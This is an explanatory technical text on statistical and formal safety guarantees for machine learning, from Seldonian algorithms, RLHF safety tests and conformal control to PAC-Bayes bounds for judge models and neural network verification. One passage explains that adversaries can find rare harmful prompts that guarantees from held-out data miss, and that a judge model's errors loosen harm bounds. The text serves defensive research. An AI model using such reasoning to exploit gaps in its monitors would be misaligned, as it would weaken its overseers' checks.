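Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They predicted each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. Linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 to 0.28 points between the average errors. A quasi-Seldonian version of linear regression had to keep the gap within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. It always returned a model, and the gap was 0.03, though its errors were slightly larger overall.

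A penalty on the gap can also work, but only with the right weight. Ordinary regression with a weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26. A weight of 1 brought the average gap down to 0.04, but the gap still exceeded 0.05 too often. Adding the safety test to the version with a weight of 0.1 reduced the gap to 0.03, so the user doesn't have to guess the right weight to be safe.

Each of the 43,303 training runs in this experiment left out one student, so the runs used almost the same data and are closer to one trial of the guarantee than to thousands. A second experiment, with 250 trials for each size of training set, tests the guarantee better. The task was to predict whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness in turn. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms always broke the constraint in fewer than 5 per cent of trials, while each of two existing methods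 designed for fairness broke it more often under at least one definition. With little data, however, the Seldonian algorithms often found no solution, and their accuracy was sometimes lower.

The insulin experiment concerns the dose before a meal. Thomas and colleagues used a standard formula,

dose = (glucose − 108) / CF + carbohydrate / CR,

in which CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. For a glucose of 158 mg/dL and a meal of 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF = 12.5 and CR = 10 give 4 + 6 = 10 units. These settings are nearly ideal for the simulated adult in the experiment. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5 the dose is 12.1 units, and this adult often becomes hypoglycaemic.

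They supposed that a physician had proposed a range for each setting, and that the range included dangerous values. On each simulated day the patient used a random pair of settings from the range. The algorithm then chose one of 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original, or kept the original. It judged each smaller range using the days whose settings fell inside it, together with a rough model of the patient that reduced the noise. Because there were so few candidates, it could divide δ among them instead of splitting the data.

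The constraint required 95 per cent confidence that low glucose would not become more prevalent than under the physician's range. Prevalence was measured as the average squared distance below 108 mg/dL, so mild dips also counted. For comparison, the researchers ran the same algorithm without the constraint. Its metric penalised lows twice as heavily as highs, but with little data it often chose settings that made lows worse. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose such settings in 200 trials. It sometimes found an improvement after one month of data, and always did after about 180 days.

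No failures in 200 trials gives an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the failure rate, well below the permitted 5 per cent. However, the patient was simulated, and the guarantee is relative to the physician's settings. A patient whose glucose drops every night under those settings might still have lows every night under the new ones. The guarantee is stronger than a clinical trial's in one respect, because it applies to this particular patient rather than to a population average.

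### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and a search adjusts the language model to score well with that network. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, trains two such networks, a reward model that scores how helpful a response is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is.

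The search maximises the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold τ. A t-test on held-out prompts then gives an upper bound on the average cost, and the algorithm returns the language model only if this bound is at most τ. If the average of the sampled costs follows a normal distribution, the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is provably at most δ.

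To check the theorem, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times with δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate data set. With no failures in 30 runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5 per cent, just below the 10 per cent that δ allows.

They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost but has no safety test, using a 3-billion-parameter model at five thresholds. Both methods produced safe models at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7. Only HC-RLHF did so at −9 and −12, although there was just one run for each threshold. The test did not seem to make the model less helpful. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts, it rated those from HC-RLHF more helpful in 55 per cent of cases and less helpful in 30 per cent.

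The guarantee covers the average score from a learned cost model, which is a proxy for harm. Like average glucose, average cost can hide a rare disaster. If 99 responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 100, the average is −3.95, well below a threshold of 0. A user who wants to limit rare, high-cost responses should define g as the probability that the cost exceeds some level. The 3/n rule then applies again, so guaranteeing a low probability requires a lot of data.

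### Guarantees about expected risk

Conformal risk control is a cheaper method with a different kind of guarantee. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, summarise it. The designer has an adjustable setting λ, and raising λ can never increase the loss. For the pump, λ might be the glucose level at which insulin delivery stops, and the loss might be 1 on a day with a low and 0 otherwise. From n days of data, the method picks the smallest λ for which

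(n / (n + 1)) × average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss and α the tolerated risk. The second term treats the next day as if it were certain to be the worst possible. With 999 days and α = 5 per cent, λ is acceptable if it leads to lows on at most 49 of them. To certify a single controller at 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the exact calculation would allow 38 lows, and Hoeffding's inequality only 11.

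The method can accept more failures because it guarantees only that the expected loss on the next day is at most α. This expectation averages over both the next day and the data the designer happened to collect. Suppose 100 hospitals each adjust the pump on their own data. If 90 of them get pumps that fail on 1 per cent of days and 10 get pumps that fail on 41 per cent, the average is 5 per cent, so the expected-risk guarantee holds.

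A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 excludes this case, since only about five hospitals in 100 may end up above the limit. But it doesn't restrict how often those five pumps fail. If they failed every day and the other 95 failed on 5 per cent of days, the average failure rate would be 9.75 per cent. Neither guarantee implies the other. A regulator who approves thousands of separately adjusted devices might reasonably care about the average, while the high-probability guarantee is more useful to a hospital that will adjust its pumps once.

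*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to deciding how far a new policy may depart from an old one known to be safe. The method caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy gives 4, 5 or 6 units of insulin with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new policy reverses them to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With β = 2, the cap on 6 units is 0.2, so the probabilities become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.17, 0.5 and 0.33 after rescaling. In this example, a very small β gives back the safe policy, and a β of 6 or more gives the new one.

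To choose β, the method starts from a small value and raises it in steps. At each step it estimates the capped policy's risk from the safe policy's data, giving more weight to actions that the capped policy would take more often. It stops before the estimate plus a worst-case allowance exceeds α. The designer needs to know how likely each policy is to take each action, but not how the patient's body responds.

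The theorem bounds the expected loss by α + max(α, B − α) × ε, where ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single data point. If α is 5 per cent, B is 1 and ε is 0.02, the bound is 6.9 per cent. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

In one of their experiments, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Without the method, over 80 per cent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method limited this share, and a tolerance somewhat above 60 per cent led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a related experiment, they filtered doubtful claims out of medical answers to limit the share of false ones. Their expected-risk method kept more true claims than a high-probability method at the same nominal limit.

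### PAC-Bayes bounds

A safety test uses data that could have gone into training. Some bounds avoid this by giving complex models a larger margin. They extend the idea of dividing δ among candidates, but with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, the designer assigns each possible model h a share P(h), and the shares add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

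true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A common choice is to give a share of about 2⁻ᵇ to a model that takes b bits to write down, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b. As *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains, even a model with billions of parameters can then have a strong guarantee if it fits the data and compresses well. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a model of 80 bits has a margin of 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. Eight billion parameters of 16 bits each would give a margin above 2,000. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, that bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

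PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply when training returns a probability distribution Q over models. They limit the average error of a model drawn at random from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q, replaces ln(1/P(h)). Suppose P gives a million dosing formulas equal probability and Q is spread evenly over the thousand that work well. The divergence is ln 1,000 = 6.9, whereas choosing a single formula would give ln 1,000,000 = 13.8.

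In 2017 Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to get a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that their bound holds for a network with random parameters and not for a single fixed network. Similarly, a 2024 bound for the language model Llama 2 covers a version compressed to 2 bits per parameter and need not hold for the original.

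The early bounds for language models also concern how well a model predicts the next token (roughly, the next word), which is a poor indicator of harm. More recent work covers other quantities. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the performance of an optimised prompt, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives bounds for models trained with rewards that a program can check.

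The closest to safety are the bounds of Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. A judge is a language model that decides whether another model's response is safe. Lamb and colleagues bound the probability that the judge's verdict differs from the correct label, for a random prompt and the response that a fixed model gives to it. They start from an existing judge, train only a small adjustment to it, and compress the adjustment. The original judge adds nothing to the description length, because it was fixed before anyone drew the data. (If the judge's original training had included the same data, the bound would not be valid.)

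For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adjustment took 576 bits, of which 512 stored one scale factor per layer. Sharing a single scale factor across all layers cut the total to 80 bits. With 10,000 examples, this would reduce the margin in the simple formula above from 14.2 to 5.4 points. Lamb and colleagues, who use a tighter formula, tested five judges on four data sets with two measures of error. The shared scale factor gave the tightest bound in all 40 cases, and the complexity of the adjustment affected the bound more than the size of the judge did.

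It is less clear that these bounds are better than a safety test. Holding out about a twentieth of the 10,000 examples and applying Hoeffding's inequality to them would also give a margin of 5.4 points. The advantages of PAC-Bayes are that it leaves every example available for training, which matters when expert labels are scarce, and that it indicates which features of a model help it to generalise. An overall error rate can also make a judge look better than it is. If 2 per cent of responses are harmful, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 2 per cent of the time.

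### When the assumptions fail

All these methods treat the data points as independent, or at least as interchangeable, but days from the same patient are not independent. Suppose one patient in ten is prone to frequent lows, and the designer tests the pump on ten patients for 100 days each. The probability that the sample includes no such patient is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and in that case all 1,000 days may be clean. The 3/n rule would then give a bound of 0.3 per cent, although a tenth of all patients are in danger. If the designer counts patients instead of days, ten clean results give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of patients who have trouble.

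The days of use must also resemble the days of the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their guarantee may weaken as users change how they phrase requests, and Prinster and colleagues say that a policy may need recalibrating if the situations it faces change. A designer who can limit the change can still adjust the bound. If no kind of day becomes more than three times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can at most triple, so a bound of 0.3 per cent becomes 0.9 per cent. This adjustment does not cover kinds of day that never occurred in the test.

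UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists follow-up work that relies on weaker assumptions, including algorithms for environments that change over time, a new city with different demographics, and training data that someone has corrupted. These algorithms must still assume something about the change, because data from one kind of situation cannot bound failures in an unrelated one.

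Somebody must also be able to measure the harm. This can be quite easy for the pump. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* explains that a medical researcher can mark which blood glucose records contain a low without knowing which settings caused it. But Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

When a network does the measuring, its errors add to the bound. A response can be harmful only if the judge flags it or the judge is wrong, so

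P(harm) ≤ P(judge flags harm) + P(judge is wrong).

If a test shows that the judge flags at most 1 per cent of responses, and a certificate limits the judge's error to 5 per cent, the bound on the harm rate is 6 per cent. To certify a harm rate of one in a million, the designer would need a judge whose error rate is also below one in a million, and millions of correctly labelled examples to prove it. The certificate also lapses whenever the model being judged changes, so a developer who trains a model to satisfy a judge cannot keep using the judge's old certificate.

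Adversaries are the hardest case for guarantees from held-out data. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a language model explain how to build a weapon. A test on three million random prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the resulting bound of one in a million on the failure rate would be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who finds the prompt can send it every time. The test data may include known attacks, as Lamb and colleagues note, but the guarantee then covers future attacks only if they come from the same distribution, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for new ones. To rule out such a prompt, a proof has to cover every possible input, however unlikely.

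## Proving properties of a trained network

A proof about a trained network usually shows that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. For the pump, X might be every combination of a sensor reading from 40 to 90 mg/dL and a rate of change from −3 to 3 mg/dL per minute, and Y might be all doses up to half a unit. Once training is over, the network is a fixed formula, so the claim is either true or false. A proof covers every input in X, including any that random tests would miss.

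### Bounding a network's output

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A tiny example is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.2.

The simplest way to check the specification is interval bound propagation, which carries a range of values through the network one layer at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The other term has the same bounds, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification. The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between the two inputs. The bound is loose because the method treats the two terms separately, although they cannot both be positive.

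Splitting the problem into two cases recovers the bound y ≤ 1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1.

Linear relaxation can avoid the split by bounding each ReLU with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Write z for x₁ − x₂. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. Similarly, ReLU(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. When the two lines are added, z cancels:

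y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1.

A lower bound works the same way, except that we can choose any line αz with α between 0 and 1, since each of these never rises above ReLU(z). Using a slope of 1 for the first term and 0 for the second gives y ≥ z, which allows y to be −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, which chooses such slopes by gradient search. A badly chosen slope makes the bound looser but never false, so the guarantee does not depend on how well this search goes.

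### Branch and bound

The bound from relaxation can be too loose to prove a property. If the second term of the example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead, the true maximum of y is still 1, but the two lines add up to x₁ + 0.5, which can reach 1.5. Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting only the cases that the relaxation cannot settle.

1. If x₁ < x₂, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. This case meets the specification and needs no more work.
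2. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first term is exactly x₁ − x₂, but the relaxed bound on y is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can still reach 1.5. The verifier splits this case on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1.
3. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive or zero, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If it is negative, y = x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1.

Every case is now below 1.2, which completes the proof. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the formula is linear and its maximum is easy to find. With enough time, branch and bound therefore either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Researchers call such a verifier complete, whereas an incomplete one may stop without doing either.

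The condition that defines a case can also tighten its bound. Over the whole square, x₁ − x₂ can be as large as 1, but in the case x₁ < x₂ it is negative. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) therefore adds β(x₂ − x₁) to the bound. Because x₂ − x₁ is positive in this case, the result is a valid upper bound for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 gives the best one, 0. This takes much less computation than solving a separate optimisation problem for each case, and a user who stops the program early still gets a valid bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN combines the adjustable slopes with multipliers like β, and runs on graphics processors.

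### Why verification is hard

Verifying a network with n ReLUs may require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A family of test problems in the 2026 competition illustrates the reason. The problems' designer took random logic formulas, such as "(A or not B or C) and (B or not C or D)", and turned each into a small ReLU network with one input per variable. One output reaches 1 if the inputs make the formula true, and the other rises above 0 if any input is not 0 or 1. Proving that no input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second of at most 0 is the same as proving that the formula can never be true. A verifier that was fast on every network could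 therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true.

The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and many useful problems are easier. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advises whether to turn. Each has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, corrects these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. In practice, it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

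Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Proving these properties does not show whether following the advice prevents a collision, since that also depends on how both aircraft move.

The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The 2026 competition gave tools 186 properties of the same networks to check, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled many in about two seconds each. It proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so verification is also useful for finding faults in a network.

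### How large a network can be

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the questions on the 2026 main track (3,164 of 3,373). The table shows its results for five kinds of network.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled | Time limit per question |
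|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box of inputs | 418 | 662 | 0 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after a tiny change to an image | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same class after a small change to an image | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 seconds |
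| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes on average |

These percentages are not general success rates, because entrants proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include, and the proposers of some had removed the easy questions. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but if only a few pixels change, most of its ReLUs probably keep the same sign and need no splitting. Another benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five adjustable inputs, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 questions.

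Transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify. They multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and use several functions that are not made of straight pieces. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The verifier had to show that the class stays the same when every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 1. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, against 123 for alpha-beta-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed images with counterexamples that an attack could find, so an unsound verifier could score well. ACT also gave 10 wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, and its result needs independent confirmation.

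Work on larger language models has so far relaxed the standard of proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, keeps the same next token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 54 per cent of 50 samples when it multiplied its error estimate by 1.5, but some certificates in the experiments were false with that multiplier. A multiplier of 2 removed every false certificate the researchers could detect and reduced the share of samples certified to 40 per cent. Because they chose the multiplier by experiment, the result is good evidence of stability but not a sound proof.

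Kimi K2, a language model released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest of the vision transformers. The set of inputs is also far larger. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a property of a whole reply involves running the network again for every token. Faster computers alone will not close this gap, but shorter proofs might, such as proofs that use an explanation of how the network works internally.

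### Training a network so that it can be verified

Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. The first example above can also be written as y = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), but intervals then give an upper bound of 3 instead of 2. One set of competition problems, Relusplitter, deliberately uses networks that have been rewritten into equivalent ones that are harder to verify.

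Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the metric it optimises. For each training image, interval propagation gives an upper bound on how far a wrong class's score could exceed the right class's score after any permitted change to the image. Gradient search then lowers this bound along with the ordinary error. A separate verifier checks the trained network, so a failed search results in no certificate rather than a false one.

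Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained in this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one network has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent when each colour value may change by up to 2 out of 255. For changes of up to 8, a network of the same design has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent. Ordinary training gets well over 90 per cent on these photographs, so obtaining the certificates means accepting much lower accuracy.

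Even after certified training, verification can take too long. A wider version of the first network has a higher accuracy on ordinary images, 85.4 per cent, but a certified accuracy of only 60.3 per cent. Alpha-beta-CROWN had not reached a result after 1,000 seconds for 14 per cent of the images, some of which may be safe.

Each of these certificates covers the neighbourhood of one test image, so a new photograph needs a new proof. A pump that receives a reading every five minutes might have time to verify a small network around each one, but its designer would do better to prove a property for the whole range of readings in advance.

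### Randomised smoothing

A different method gives up on analysing the network's insides and changes how people use it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, add random noise to the input many times, and take the class that f returns most often. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

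R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy input, and p_B is the probability that it returns the second most common class. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.645.

Suppose a network uses the last 12 sensor readings to decide whether to suspend insulin, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. If the network chooses "suspend" for 95 per cent of noisy copies, then R = 5 × 3.29 = 16.4 mg/dL. The overall size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the individual readings, so the decision stays the same if one reading is wrong by 16 mg/dL, or if all twelve are wrong by 4.7 mg/dL each.

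The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with the 95 per cent, which is one whose two classes meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. Moving the input 10 mg/dL (one standard deviation) towards this boundary lowers the probability of "suspend" from 95 to 74 per cent, so "suspend" is still the majority decision. At 16.4 mg/dL the probability falls to 50 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

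Since f can be anything, the method works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With colour values rescaled from 0 to 1, they certified 49 per cent of test images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5, and 12 per cent at a radius of 3. A change of size 1 could move one colour value from 0 to 255 on the original scale, or a thousand values by 8 each.

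Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling and holds only with high confidence. If the network assigns all of 100,000 noisy copies of an input to the same class, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is 3.8σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) likewise puts the largest achievable radius at around 4σ. A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that suggest this trade-off is inherent.

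Smoothing proves only that the answer stays the same within a given radius, not that it is correct. If the system stops insulin when the pump should have kept delivering it, a certificate with a radius of 16 mg/dL means that the system would make the same mistake on any input within 16 mg/dL of the original.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs about networks treat their parameters and outputs as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, but to 1 if it subtracts the two large numbers before adding 1. Two chips that do the same additions in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network. If the proven maximum dose is 0.5 units, a rounding error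 in the last digit is medically harmless. Rounding matters more when the network chooses between options with nearly equal scores, because it may change the choice.

The competition's organisers met this problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on the whole specification, so in principle one tool could prove a property that another refuted, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output missed the specification by up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample kept its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise tools that had claimed a proof. They acknowledge that how borderline cases are classified still depends on how the reference software rounds.

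A designer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property, such as a maximum dose of 0.49 units, and separately proving that rounding on the pump's chip cannot add more than 0.01 units. The verifier also makes rounding errors, so it must round its upper bounds up and its lower bounds down.

Verifiers contain ordinary bugs as well. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Unless a verifier produces a proof that a separate program can check, users have to trust all of its code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

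### The missing specification

The second obstacle, after computation, is defining the property to be proved. For an insulin pump, "at most half a unit when the sensor reads below 90" is easy to write down, and today's verifiers may well be able to handle a network small enough for the pump. (Proving a property of the patient's glucose also requires a model of the body and a certificate for the whole control loop.) Nobody has a comparable definition of "harmless" for a language model. With unlimited computing power, a verifier could settle any precise question about which prompts lead to which outputs, but somebody would still have to define which outputs are harmful.

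The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest. Their benchmark, safeNLP, covers harmful medical advice and chatbots that must admit to being machines. Its designers took sentences that a classifier should recognise, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variants with the same meaning. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires a small network to correctly classify every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence.

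Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, but 662 answers were counterexamples, even though the designers had trained the networks to be robust within such boxes. The box also represents a meaning poorly, because it may contain points that match no sentence, or a sentence that means something else, and may exclude a new paraphrase. The proof does not cover the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

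A developer could instead define a harmful reply as one that a judge model scores above some threshold. This specification is precise, and a verifier could in principle check it for every prompt. But the proof would not rule out harmful replies that the judge misses.

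## Shortening proofs by explaining how a network works

Explaining how a network calculates its answers can shorten a proof about it. Suppose somebody studies the parameters of a pump's dosing network and proves that the dose never falls when the glucose reading rises. They can then prove that the dose is at most half a unit for every reading from 40 to 90 mg/dL by checking only the dose at 90. Without the explanation, a verifier would have to bound the dose over the whole range, perhaps by splitting it into many cases.

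Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by describing what its parameters do as an algorithm that a person can follow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny single-layer transformers from different random starting points. Each one reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

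All 151 networks work in much the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each number in the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In these networks, the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1, and the network copies the numbers with the most weight to its output. If the input is 12, 50, 51, 20, the 51 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and the 50 gets nearly all the rest. If the second-largest number is 30 instead of 50, the 51 gets practically all the weight.

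Each proof consists of an argument and a calculation. The argument, which people write once, shows that a program never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The calculation is a run of that program on one network. Since the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 programs, and the table gives average results for six.

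| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, but add worst cases separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group small numbers and simplify the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2 million | 0.0003% |

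Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but adding a fifth number to each input would make the proof about 80 times longer.

The 34-million-operation proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Because of this, a network that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on more complicated ones. For the input 12, 30, 51, 20, the simple inputs have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as 12, 12, 51, 20 and 30, 30, 51, 20. There are at most 64³ (262,144) combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. The bound falls to 95.3 per cent because an input counts as wrong unless the proof shows that the network gets it right.

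The shorter proofs rely on the explanation of attention. Numbers well below the largest get hardly any weight, so the proofs group them together and assume the worst effect any of them could have on the answer.

The bound a proof gives depends heavily on how it combines worst cases. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd. Another part contributes −10 or 0 in the same two cases, give or take 1. The total is never below −1. But adding the lowest value of each part gives 0 − 11 = −11, even though the first value occurs only when the largest number is odd and the second only when it is even. If the proof first moves the second part's average (−10 or 0) into the first part, the two cancel and the bound is −1. In the real networks, this step raised the proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

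### Why unexplained noise loosens the bound

A proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. In these networks, one simple pattern (larger numbers get more attention) accounts for nearly all of the table of attention scores. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, but the rest is not zero. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues generally got tighter bounds for networks where the main pattern was more dominant.

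The remainder becomes a serious problem when a proof combines several approximations. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each smaller table with its main pattern and bounding the four remainders separately. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

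Random errors mostly cancel, but a proof cannot assume that they do. If a network adds up 1,000 errors of 0.01 with random signs, the total is typically about 0.3, but in the worst case it is 10. To rule out the worst case, the proof needs a reason why the errors do not all have the same sign. The only way to establish this may be to multiply the tables in full, which is the work the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short, human-readable reason exists.

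### Proofs about other networks

The networks that find a maximum also lack the ReLU layers that hold many of a language model's parameters. Earlier explanations of networks that add numbers as on a clock face treated the ReLU layer as a black box. One of them listed the layer's output for every input, which is no shorter than brute force. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) replaces the list with the explanation that the layer carries out numerical integration. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm for one-layer transformers that include a ReLU layer. The algorithm can prove that a given text "overwhelms" such a transformer, meaning that the output is the same whatever else follows, up to a certain length.

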